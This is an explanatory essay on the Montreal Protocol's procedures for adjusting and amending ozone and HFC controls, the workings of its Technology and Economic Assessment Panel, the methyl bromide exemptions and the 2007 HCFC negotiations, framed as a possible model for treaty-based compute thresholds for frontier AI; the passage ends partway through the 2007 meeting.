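# The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure and whether it could work for frontier AI controls

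## The ozone treaty and its two ways of changing the rules

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty, limits the production and consumption of those substances. It has 198 parties, including the European Union and every UN member state. Unusually, the parties can tighten an existing limit by a decision at their yearly meeting. The decision binds all of them, including any that voted against it, without a new round of ratification (the formal consent, often through a parliament, by which a state accepts a treaty). A state that joins therefore accepts limits that have not yet been set. Can states really commit themselves in advance to stricter technical limits, and could the same arrangement work for controls on frontier AI?

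Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that wants to regulate these models needs a way to tell which ones a rule covers. A common stand-in for capability is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 operations. Such a threshold goes out of date as chips and training methods improve, so a treaty built on one would need a way to change it.

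### The ozone problem and the two treaties

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which break ozone down. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone above their station at Halley Bay. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so no country can protect the ozone above it by acting alone.

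Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. *The Ozone Treaties*, a booklet that prints the Convention and the Protocol as they stood after 2018, shows that the Convention's parties promise only "appropriate measures", research and exchange of information. The Convention sets no numerical limit on any chemical, but it does establish a regular conference, a procedure for adopting protocols, and rules for amending them.

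Governments adopted the Protocol, which set numerical limits, on 16 September 1987. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), covers five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires. For CFCs, it limited each party to its 1986 level from the middle of 1989, 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze. Developing countries with low consumption (Article 5 parties) could wait ten years longer. The Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it by then. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) put that consumption at about 1,149,000 tonnes, based on the data or estimates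 of 66 countries and the European Economic Community.

### How the Protocol counts

The treaty limits production and consumption, and gives both words a technical meaning. Production is what a country makes minus what it destroys by an approved method. A later amendment also subtracted what factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so gas counts as consumed even while it sits in a warehouse. Leaks from old refrigerators do not count. This definition lets a government calculate consumption from factory and customs records. Each limit is a percentage of a baseline, which is the level in a reference year (1986 for the original chemicals).

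Some chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so the Protocol gives each one an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone it destroys per kilogram relative to CFC-11. In the 1987 annex, the potential is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113, 0.6 for CFC-115 and 10 for halon-1301. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's potential and adds up the results within each group of chemicals. Most of the treaty's limits apply to this sum, called the calculated level.

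Take an invented country with these figures for one year, in tonnes:

| Chemical | Produced | Imported | Exported | Consumed | Potential | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 1.0 | 700 |
| CFC-113 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| CFC-115 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,500 | 200 | 300 | 1,400 | | 1,220 |

The country's calculated level of consumption is 1,220 weighted tonnes. If the year is 1986, that is also its baseline, so the 80 per cent limit is 976 and the 50 per cent limit is 610. To get down to 976, the country must cut 244 weighted tonnes, and it may choose which CFCs to cut. It could give up 244 tonnes of CFC-11 or 305 tonnes of CFC-113. Cutting halons would not help, because they form a separate group with a separate limit.

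### What an adjustment can change

An adjustment changes numbers of this kind. Article 2(9), as currently worded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, allows the parties to adjust the potentials in the annexes and to decide on "further adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption, including their scope, amount and timing. For the invented country, a decision to replace 80 per cent with 50 would lower its limit from 976 to 610 without changing the method of calculation. A decision to raise the potential of CFC-113 from 0.8 to 1.0 would make the same 500 tonnes count as 500 instead of 400. The drafters in 1987 expected the potentials to be revised. A footnote to their annex describes them as estimates open to periodic revision, and the value for one of the halons is listed as "to be determined".

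The phrase "adjustments and reductions" does not obviously limit the parties to tightening the controls. It is broad enough to cover a later date or a small exemption as well as a deeper cut.

An adjustment must be based on an expert assessment, for which the parties rely partly on their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. Unless the decision provides otherwise, it takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, circulates it. The Protocol also forbids reservations, so a state cannot join while exempting itself from Article 2(9), the adjustment clause. A party that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

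Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment. Under Article 2(10), a decision to add a substance to an annex or remove one, along with the controls that should apply to it, must follow the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention. A two-thirds vote is also enough to adopt an amendment if consensus fails, but the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. By default, it enters into force among those states on the ninetieth day after two thirds of the parties have ratified it. For a state that ratifies later, it takes effect ninety days after that state's own ratification. An amendment can set a lower threshold, and several have required only twenty ratifications.

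The Convention also contains an intermediate, opt-out procedure. Under its Article 10, a change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing. New chemicals are not added this way, even though the chemicals are listed in annexes, because Article 10 applies only where a protocol has no rule of its own, and the Protocol has one in Article 2(10). The states that wrote the Protocol thus departed from the Convention's default in opposite directions, removing the right to object for chemicals already under control and requiring each state's express consent for new ones.

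The treaties do not explain why adjustments cannot add new chemicals, but there is a sensible reason. A state that ratified the original Protocol could estimate the cost of the strictest possible adjustment. The annex named eight chemicals and the preamble gave their elimination as the ultimate objective, so the worst case was zero production and consumption of those eight. If adjustments could have added chemicals, the state could not have estimated that cost, because the next chemical might have been one on which a large domestic industry depended.

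Article 2(9) applies only to "controlled substances" as the treaty defines them, and a substance can be listed in an annex without meeting that definition. In June 1990 the parties met in London and adopted an amendment, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), which put hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful first replacements for CFCs, into a new Annex C. The amendment classed them as "transitional substances", which meant that parties had to report data on them but faced no limits. An adjustment could not have capped HCFCs, because the definition of a controlled substance covered only Annexes A and B. A later amendment, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (1992), adopted in Copenhagen, extended the definition to Annex C and to a new Annex E, which holds the pesticide methyl bromide.

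### Sorting the proposals of 1989

The best evidence of how governments understood the line comes from the months before the London meeting, when they had a pile of proposals and had to decide which procedure each one needed. A group of government lawyers did the sorting in Geneva in November 1989. Some of the results, from UNEP's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group* (1989):

| Proposal | Procedure |
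|---|---|
| Cut CFCs further and end them by 2000 | Adjustment |
| Halve halon consumption, then end it | Adjustment |
| Limit carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents not yet under control | Amendment |
| Change the voting rule for adjustments | Amendment |
| Bring forward a ban on exports to states outside the treaty | Amendment |
| Create a fund for developing countries | Amendment |
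| Forbid new factories for CFCs and halons | Either |
| Stop subtracting exports to non-parties a year earlier, in 1992 | Either |

Most of these results are easy to predict from the text, but the last two rows are less obvious. A ban on new factories concerns chemicals already on the list, but it limits the capacity to produce them rather than the amount produced. The lawyers simply recorded both procedures as possible. For the exports rule, they gave reasons for each view. The change would alter how countries compute consumption, so it could count as an adjustment of production if the experts' assessment had dealt with the economics. But it could also be seen as altering the system "in such a fundamental way that the Parties would not have intended" it as a mere adjustment. The lawyers did not choose between the two views.

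The Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments is clear for new chemicals, but not for new kinds of limit on chemicals it already controls. A treaty that copied Article 2(9) would have the same ambiguity unless it listed what counts as an adjustment more fully than the Protocol does.

### The subparagraph that London deleted

The 1987 version of Article 2(10) was longer than today's, and the extra part made the line between the two ways of changing the rules harder to find. Subparagraph (a) was nearly the same as the whole present paragraph, which lets the parties decide to add or remove substances, following Article 9 of the Convention. Under subparagraph (b), any such decision "shall become effective, provided that it has been accepted" by two thirds of the parties present and voting.

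The two parts are hard to reconcile. Under Article 9, states must still ratify after a vote. Read on its own, (b) makes the vote final, so a two-thirds majority could have put a new chemical under control without further consent. On that reading, the 1987 Protocol would have had something close to an adjustment procedure for new chemicals as well as old ones.

The lawyers in Geneva admitted that the paragraph was difficult, but agreed that it was best to read it as "requiring the application of Article 9 of the Vienna Convention without qualification". In their view, subparagraph (b) was "redundant", and the proposal before them was to delete it for clarity. This reasoning is weak, because a clause that makes a decision effective on a vote seems to contradict one that requires ratification. Governments could also have removed the contradiction by deleting the reference to Article 9, but none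 of the proposals in the group's report does so. UNEP's *Report of the Legal Draft Group on Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) shows that by the following March the draft contained the deletion without brackets or alternatives, while the voting rule for adjustments still had two competing versions. This suggests, but does not prove, that nobody fought for the reading that would have let decisions take effect on a vote.

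The London Amendment then deleted (b) and left (a) as the whole paragraph. On the lawyers' reading, this changed nothing in law, but a majority could no longer cite the text to claim that it had bound an unwilling state to controls on a chemical the state never agreed to control. The amendment also removed the words "from 1986 levels" from Article 2(9), because the baseline for the newly listed chemicals was 1989.

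At the London meeting, the parties used both procedures. They adjusted the limits on CFCs and halons, and these changes bound every party. They also amended the treaty to control carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs, but the amendment bound only the parties that ratified it. Those that didn't ratify risked losing trade, because the amendment also treats a party that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical, and parties must ban such trade with non-parties.

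### HFCs, which no adjustment could reach

The clearest example of this limit on adjustments is the more recent case of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry adopted them in place of CFCs and HCFCs because they contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone. But they are strong greenhouse gases, and some cause thousands of times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide. By the late 2000s the parties had long experience of adjusting limits on refrigerants, but they could not use adjustments to limit HFCs because no annex listed them.

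The Federated States of Micronesia proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a similar one in 2010. The parties adopted an amendment at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Sweden's ratification in November 2017 was the twentieth, enough for the Kigali Amendment to enter into force on 1 January 2019. China and India joined in 2021, and the United States in October 2022, six years after its adoption. In late 2026, about twenty parties to the Protocol, including Iran, Iraq and Algeria, had still not joined the amendment.

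The amendment procedure caused only part of this delay. Countries spent seven of the years reaching agreement, and an adjustment also needs agreement, or at least a very large majority. The procedure caused the delay after 2016, when the limits bound nobody for two years and then, for much longer, bound only some countries.

The Kigali Amendment listed HFCs in a new Annex F and set their limits in a new Article 2J. HFCs do not deplete ozone, so the parties measure them in carbon dioxide equivalents, weighting each gas by its global warming potential instead of its ozone-depleting potential. For most developed countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013 plus 15 per cent of the country's HCFC baseline, which allows for users who had not yet switched from HCFCs to HFCs. Their limit was 90 per cent of the baseline from 2019 and has been 60 per cent since 2024. It falls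 to 30 per cent in 2029, 20 per cent in 2034 and 15 per cent from 2036. Developing countries follow later schedules.

The parties can now adjust those percentages and dates under Article 2(9), and the Kigali Amendment also lets them adjust the global warming potentials. They could lower the 2029 limit from 30 per cent to 20 at a yearly meeting, and no state would have to ratify the change. Adjustments bind all parties, but a tighter HFC schedule could hardly bind the minority that have not accepted the amendment, because they have no HFC limit to adjust.

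Advocates of a faster schedule can point to early results. Almost all parties met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In *10 Years After Kigali*, written for the American environmental group NRDC, Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) call for stronger implementation and faster action. Funding is the harder part. When the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, they were negotiating the fund that pays for developing countries' compliance, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). TEAP expected the fund to need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029.

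## Getting the technical assessment from the expert panel

Article 2(9) allows adjustments only if they are "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". For example, the parties can lower the HFC limit for 2029 only after an assessment has covered the HFC controls.

*The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's guide for new delegates, reproduces Article 6. The parties had to assess the treaty's controls in 1990 and must reassess them at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they cover. The experts then have a year to report.

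Under this wording, the experts report their conclusions, and the parties then assess their own controls in light of them. Article 2(9) therefore bases an adjustment on the parties' own assessment, and they don't have to follow the experts' conclusions.

### What each panel contributes

Three panels carry out the assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists around the world, reports on the state of the ozone layer and the atmospheric science behind it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, mostly photobiologists and photochemists, studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers technology and economics, which had separate panels until the two merged in 1990.

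Suppose a government proposes to end the use of a refrigerant five years early. Atmospheric scientists can calculate how much chlorine that would keep out of the stratosphere, and the effects panel can estimate how the change in ultraviolet light would affect skin cancer and crops. Neither group can tell whether a shopkeeper in a hot country will be able to buy a refrigerator that uses a substitute, so the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has to assess that, along with when factories could supply enough of the substitute and what the change would cost.

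The panels also check the figures that governments report. TEAP's committees add up emissions from production and use, while atmospheric scientists infer them from measurements of the air, and the two totals sometimes differ. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) notes that publications from China point to unexplained methyl bromide emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The parties also asked TEAP and the scientific panel for a joint update in 2026 on HFC-23, a by-product gas, because reported emissions did not match the atmospheric measurements.

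### How far the condition constrains the parties

The condition is legally loose. Article 2(9) does not require that an expert panel recommend the adjustment, or that the new limit match a figure in a report. The parties themselves decide whether the condition is met. A party that lost a vote could argue that the majority had ignored the assessment, but it would have trouble finding a court to hear the case. For states that have not accepted a court or arbitration in advance, the Vienna Convention's dispute procedure ends in a conciliation commission, whose award is only a recommendation.

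The assessment requirement constrains the parties more when the experts have not looked at a subject at all. The lawyers' discussion of the exports rule in 1989 implied that the assessment helps determine what a majority may change, though it doesn't dictate the number.

The parties' practice is consistent with a loose reading of the requirement to base adjustments on assessments. The adjustments of 1990, 1992, 1995 and 2007 each came in the year after a round of assessments, and TEAP's work informed the 2007 adjustment, on HCFCs. But in 1997, three years after the previous full assessment, the parties set the end date for methyl bromide. They can also order a special report from TEAP at any time, so the four-year cycle rarely leaves them short of information.

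The condition probably matters most during negotiations. Delegates have to respond to the panel's list of substitutes if they claim that none exists, and to its list of uses without substitutes if they want a faster schedule. Governments could have set up such a panel without Article 6, but the treaty ensures that it exists before a dispute starts.

### Who sits on TEAP

The parties adopted TEAP's present rules in 2012, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, whose preamble calls it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict of interest. *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the Secretariat's separate publication of the rules, sets the panel's size at about 18 to 22 members, about half from Article 5 parties. In 2026 the panel has 21 members, of whom ten come from Article 5 parties and six are women.

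Most of the detailed work happens in technical options committees, each of which covers a group of industries. The parties create these committees by decision, and their co-chairs sit on the panel. More than 150 experts serve on the panel and its committees, all of them unpaid. TEAP gives these figures for the five committees of 2026:

| Committee | Members | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible and Rigid Foams | 19 | Gases used to make insulation and other foams |
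| Fire Suppression | About 20 | Halons and their replacements, especially in aircraft |
| Methyl Bromide | 16 | Pest control in soil, stored crops and traded goods |
| Medical and Chemicals | 39 | Inhalers, solvents, raw materials, destruction of old gases |
| Refrigeration, Air Conditioning and Heat Pumps | About 40 | The sector that uses most HFCs |

TEAP can set up a temporary task force for a question that no committee can handle alone, and can bring in outside experts if it needs them. A task force generally lasts no more than a year, unless the parties decide it should last longer. One such group estimates every three years how much money developing countries will need.

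Governments control who joins the panel. A government nominates a candidate through its national contact office, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints members for renewable terms of up to four years. Each committee's co-chairs choose its ordinary members after consulting TEAP and the candidate's government. Under the older rules, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, nominations for the panel went first to TEAP, which made a recommendation to the parties. They now go straight to the parties, so the panel has less say over its own membership.

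A drawback of that control is that governments can nominate people whose expertise the panel does not need. In 2019, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/8* urged parties to consult the co-chairs and the published list of missing skills before nominating anyone. The parties had adopted a decision with the same request the year before, and the repetition suggests that some governments had been nominating people the panel did not need.

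The parties do not strictly enforce the rules on size. The terms of reference recommend two co-chairs and about 20 members for each committee, but the two largest committees have three or four co-chairs and about twice the recommended number of members. The panel has six senior experts, although the rules suggest two to four. In July 2026, governments were still discussing how to reorganise the panel and its committees, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks.

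### Disclosure, dissent and the rule against policy advice

Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. A current representative of a party cannot serve. Every year, each member must declare any patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, paid research or advice to governments that bear on the panel's work, including relevant interests of a partner or dependant. Members must declare any material change within 30 days. A member may withhold information for reasons such as commercial confidentiality or national security, but must then take no part in discussions or decisions on that topic.

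Under the rules, holding strong views on a subject is not a conflict of interest, and the panel is meant to include people who disagree. If a panel member does have a conflict and talks fail to resolve it, three quarters of the panel can exclude that member from a defined area of work. A committee's co-chairs can do the same to an ordinary committee member, who can appeal to the panel.

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus, and the reports must reflect minority views "appropriately". The panel may attach comments to a committee's final report and, if the committee's co-chairs agree, correct facts in it, but it must otherwise pass the report to the parties unaltered. This keeps the panel from softening a specialist committee's findings. Observers may not attend the meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts, but outsiders can submit information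 beforehand or comment on the final report.

TEAP "does not recommend policy", and it may not judge a country's plans or regulations. But the 2012 rules let it make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, which the older text did not mention. The panel often writes that "parties may wish to consider" a step, as its 2026 report does when raising possible changes to the exemption process for halons in civil aviation. That comes close to policy advice, but the wording leaves the decision with governments, which can ignore the suggestion without having to reject it.

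### What TEAP adds to the science

Asthma inhalers show why the parties need a body like this. Many use HFC-134a to push the drug out of the can. Of the two replacement gases, one gives an inhaler about a tenth of the carbon footprint, and the other has almost no warming effect. An early end to HFC-134a would look easy from the climate science alone.

TEAP also describes the obstacles to switching propellants. Developing an inhaler with a new propellant takes about eight to ten years, and a given drug may work well with only one of the two gases. A single company makes almost all the medical-grade HFCs and has indicated that it will stop supplying HFC-134a in about 2030. Small manufacturers in poorer countries may lack the licences or money to switch. A limit that took effect too early could therefore leave patients without medicine. The first inhaler with one of the new gases has already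 gone on sale in Britain, so a limit that took effect too late would leave a working substitute underused.

Halon in aircraft is a harder case. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, and aircraft have since relied on recycled supplies to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The panel's *2026 Progress Report* (Maranion, Pizano and Woodcock, 2026) estimates that available halon-1301 will run out in 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. The estimate depends on assumed leakage rates and incomplete data from the aviation industry, and the committee is still trying to improve it. Even so, the estimate gives governments several years' warning of a request to resume production.

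In 2026, TEAP also evaluated a Canadian method for destroying old gases and recommended that the parties approve it. TEAP and its five committees are preparing the assessment reports they write every four years, which the Protocol's three panels will condense into a joint summary in 2027. TEAP expected to produce about ten reports in 2026.

Advice and negotiation alternate. The parties can ask for new scenarios, but the experts do the calculations. For example, TEAP published a first estimate in May of what developing countries will need from the fund for 2027 to 2029. Governments discussed it in Bangkok in July and agreed on further guidance for a supplementary report, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The supplement was due in September, before the negotiation in November.

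### How the early forecasts turned out

TEAP's forerunner judged in 1989 that it was technically feasible to cut use of the five original CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. In 1991 TEAP moved the feasible date for a near-complete phase-out to the mid-1990s. Most developed countries stopped producing and importing CFCs for ordinary uses at the start of 1996, so the date given in 1989 was about four years too late and the 1991 date was close.

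Part of the reason is that industry found substitutes faster than it had expected. Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Some turned to water-based cleaners, and others changed how they soldered so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. The limits probably sped this up, because a company has more reason to pay for research when it knows its supply will end. An estimate of what is feasible can therefore become too pessimistic once governments act on it.

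The caution was not uniform, and some changes took much longer than the CFC dates suggest. Replacing CFCs in inhalers took about 20 years because each new product needed clinical testing and approval. Aviation still has a halon problem despite several plans to solve it. The International Civil Aviation Organization had required entirely new aircraft designs to do without halon in cargo holds from 2024, but has now dropped the requirement.

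The halon committee did get one important forecast right. In 1993 and 1994 it reviewed the first requests to keep producing halons for essential uses and found that existing stocks would be enough. The parties followed its advice and refused the requests. No government has submitted another since, and recycled halon has covered the remaining uses for more than 30 years.

These cases suggest that TEAP's estimates are most likely to be too cautious where many companies can experiment cheaply, as with cleaning solvents. They give less reason to expect faster progress than TEAP estimates where one failure could kill someone and every new product needs approval. A treaty body would therefore be wrong to move every deadline earlier just because the CFC phase-out went faster than forecast.

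### Experts who work for the industry

Many of these experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals. In 2026 the co-chairs of TEAP's committees include employees of Collins Aerospace, the air-conditioning company Trane Technologies and the Japanese chemical company AGC. The medical and chemicals committee has members from the drug companies AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline and from Chemours, which sells refrigerants. The declarations in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* show other ties. One co-chair of the panel is a full-time employee of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also pays for the co-chair's participation. A senior expert runs a consultancy whose clients include trade associations and companies.

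The argument for seating industry experts is that they know what works. An engineer who has tested a fire-fighting gas in an aircraft knows how much it weighs, how it behaves in the cold and how long certification takes. A regulator would have to ask the company and could not easily tell whether its answer was honest. Industry members also take what they learn on the panel back to work. Rand and Singh (1998), in *Importance of the Teap in Technology Cooperation*, argue that this helped companies and countries adopt the substitutes. They credit the panel's objectivity to the technical and geographical diversity of its members.

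The argument against including industry experts is that they have a stake in the answer. A company that sells the old gas gains if the panel finds no substitute, while a company that sells the new one gains if the panel finds that the substitute is ready. When both sit on the same committee, each has a reason to challenge the other's exaggerations, and the consensus rule lets them do so. This is the most persuasive argument for a diverse panel, but it depends on the companies having opposed interests, which is not always the case.

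A current example is the European Union's proposal to restrict PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds, many of which persist in the environment for a very long time. Broad definitions of PFAS cover most HFCs and many of the gases meant to replace them. A TEAP report warns that sweeping restrictions could slow the move to gases that warm the climate less. Makers of both old and new fluorinated gases would welcome that conclusion. It may well be right, and the same report finds that ammonia and carbon dioxide, which contain no fluorine, are preferred in industrial refrigeration. But the committees draft in private, so outsiders cannot see how they weighed the evidence, even with a list of the members' employers.

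The way members are funded makes the problem worse. The ozone treaties' trust fund pays the travel costs of many members from developing countries. Experts from rich countries often depend on their employers or governments, and TEAP reports that some have stopped paying for travel or allowing time off. Members can spend up to half of their working time on the panel, so an independent academic from a rich country may find it harder to serve than someone whose company wants to influence the result. Paying for every member's travel would be a cheap way to widen the choice of experts.

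### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide tested the panel's influence because expert review conflicted with the wishes of a powerful government. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting to kill pests. In 1997 the parties adjusted the Protocol to require developed countries to end production and consumption by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. Under the criteria they adopted, a use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible and acceptable alternative. Even then, the parties should allow new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce the amount they use and existing stocks cannot meet the remaining need.

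The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the history of the American request in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a later lawsuit over the exemptions. In May 2002 the EPA invited users to apply. Its biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and in February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes across sixteen uses. The methyl bromide committee and TEAP evaluated each country's request and made recommendations for the parties' meeting in November 2003.

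The parties could not agree at that meeting, so they called an extraordinary one, the first in the Protocol's history. There, in March 2004, they granted the United States 8,942 tonnes for the same number of categories. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from stocks.

The amount of new production that the parties granted looks like a political bargain in which new supply would at least not rise. The United States consumed about 25,500 tonnes in the baseline year, 1991, and the treaty limited developed countries to 30 per cent of their baseline in 2003 and 2004. For the first year of the ban, the United States requested about 39 per cent, more than the treaty had allowed in either of the two previous years. The parties granted almost exactly 30 per cent in new production, a round share that a field-by-field study of strawberries,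 tomatoes and flour mills would be unlikely to produce.

The expert review did not settle the dispute, but it gave the other governments a basis for examining the US request use by use. The United States received about nine tenths of the total it wanted, with new supply covering about three quarters of that total. The governments still had to decide how much hardship for farmers counts as a "significant" disruption, and how much allowance to make for a country with a large farm lobby. Those are political judgements, even though the criteria put them alongside technical ones.

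Experts also depend on governments for data. When the EPA wrote the domestic rule, it declined to publish the size of the national stockpile. The court thought the stockpile was probably at least as large as the entire American exemption for 2005. If so, and if growers could have bought from it, the case for new production was weak under the parties' criteria. An advisory panel cannot confidently apply a test about stocks when a government keeps the total secret.

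The other parties had some leverage because the United States needed a decision. Without an agreed exemption, the ban would have applied in full from 2005. With ordinary adjustments, by contrast, the old limit stays if the parties fail to agree on a tighter one, so a powerful party that dislikes the experts' advice only has to block a decision. The exemptions were not adjustments, and the episode may make expert advice look stronger than it would be in a dispute over a new limit.

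The later history of methyl bromide supports this point. Critical-use exemptions expired unless the parties renewed them, and governments had to justify each request to the committee again. Requests dwindled, with the last one arriving in 2025 and none in 2026. Alternatives also improved over this period, so the review process does not account for all of the decline.

A second exemption does not expire. In 1992 the parties exempted quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, the fumigation of goods in trade, because they believed nothing else gave the same protection. These uses still consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, not far below what the parties had allowed the United States for 2005. Some quarantine treatments are hard to replace because they must kill a specific pest before a country will let the goods in. But Maranion and colleagues report that virtually all of the roughly 3,000 tonnes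 used for pre-shipment treatment has effective alternatives. In July 2026 they again told governments that they "may wish to consider" limiting that exemption.

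## Proposing and negotiating a tighter schedule

The parties can tighten a limit only if someone proposes the change in time. Under Article 2(9)(b), in the text published by Japan's trade ministry METI, the Secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that is to adopt it. The clause does not specify who may propose an adjustment, but in practice governments do so, alone or in groups.

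A proposal then goes to the Open-ended Working Group, a mid-year meeting of all parties that prepares decisions but cannot adopt them. If governments disagree, they usually set up a contact group, a smaller session in which delegates work through the draft text. The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision. A proposal can stall at any of these stages, but in 2007 a proposal to phase out HCFCs faster got through all of them in about six months.

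### The six-month notice

The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March 2007, according to EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*. The Secretariat had three days to circulate it, because proposals must go out at least six months before the Meeting of the Parties, which opened in Montreal on 17 September. A government that misses the deadline normally has to wait for the next year's meeting. The six months give other governments time to consult their ministries and industries, which is important when no parliament will have to ratify the result.

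Article 2(9)(b) requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment but does not specify how closely the final decision must match the proposal. In 2007 the parties adopted a baseline for developing countries that none of the proposals contained, so they evidently thought the notice had to cover the subject but not the exact figures. A stricter reading would make bargaining very slow, because every compromise would need another six months' notice.

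Meeting the deadline does not guarantee a decision. In 2001 the European Community wanted TEAP to examine whether HCFCs could be phased out before 2040. Other parties thought this premature, according to *HCFC Phase-out* (2007), a briefing for delegates by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007) reports strong opposition from developing countries at the time. In 2005 the Community proposed an adjustment to developing countries' schedule for methyl bromide, and the parties postponed considering it.

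### Six proposals for HCFCs

By June 2007, when the working group met in Nairobi, governments had submitted six proposals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Documents of the 27th Open-Ended Working Group Meeting of the Parties* (2007) lists them together in one paper, alongside the expert panels' 2006 assessments. EIA called the number unprecedented and compared their terms:

| Proposer | Baseline for developing countries | Their freeze | Their end date | End date for developed countries | Refers to the fund's terms? |
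|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | 2010 | 2012 | 2030 for three HCFCs, 2040 for some others | 2020 | Yes |
| Iceland, Norway and Switzerland | 2014, or 152% of 2005 if lower | 2015 | 2040 | 2030 | No |
| Mauritania | 2015, or 2006 plus a percentage still to be set, if lower | 2016 | 2040 | 2030 | Yes |
| Mauritius | Average of 2010 to 2012 | 2016 | 2040 | 2030 | Yes |
| Micronesia | Same as Mauritania | 2016 | 2040 | 2030 | Yes |
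| United States | 2010 | 2011 | 2030 | 2020 | No |

The proposals from developing countries all referred to the terms of the Multilateral Fund, which pays for these countries' compliance, but the two from developed countries did not. The American proposal limited only consumption, while the others also limited production.

Climate change was a large part of the motive for a tighter schedule. Some HCFCs warm the climate up to 2,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius, both island states, spoke in Montreal of their vulnerability to climate change. The United States had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, and wanted climate action outside the UN climate talks. Some delegates told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the American team had "marching orders" to bring climate into the ozone talks before two high-level climate meetings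 later that month. More sceptical observers thought the aim was to draw attention away from the UN climate process.

The working group had no power to choose between the six proposals. Its job was to find out where governments disagreed and send the matter on, and a proposal can easily stall at that stage. In July 2026, for example, Cuba asked the group to back a request for more attention to the costs faced by countries that use very little refrigerant. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), everyone who spoke sympathised with the aim, but some objected that the group had no mandate to make such a request. Cuba was to consult the others informally, but its delegate was not available to report when the item came up again in the closing session, and the group closed the item without further action.

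### What the experts supplied

In Montreal the scientific panel reported that ozone levels had stopped falling, but it could not say when the layer would recover. It named HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, among the main contributors to current ozone loss. The environmental effects panel expected all types of skin cancer to double between 2000 and 2015.

TEAP's co-chair Stephen Andersen told the meeting that the panel recommended a faster phase-out, which went further than its usual wording, "parties may wish to consider". A TEAP task force presented trends in HCFC production and urged early development of substitutes that warm the climate less, because otherwise much of the climate benefit would be lost, but the task force had not studied how cost-effective the available substitutes were. The chair of the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, which approves the fund's spending, said the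 fund had no guidelines for calculating the cost of phasing out HCFCs.

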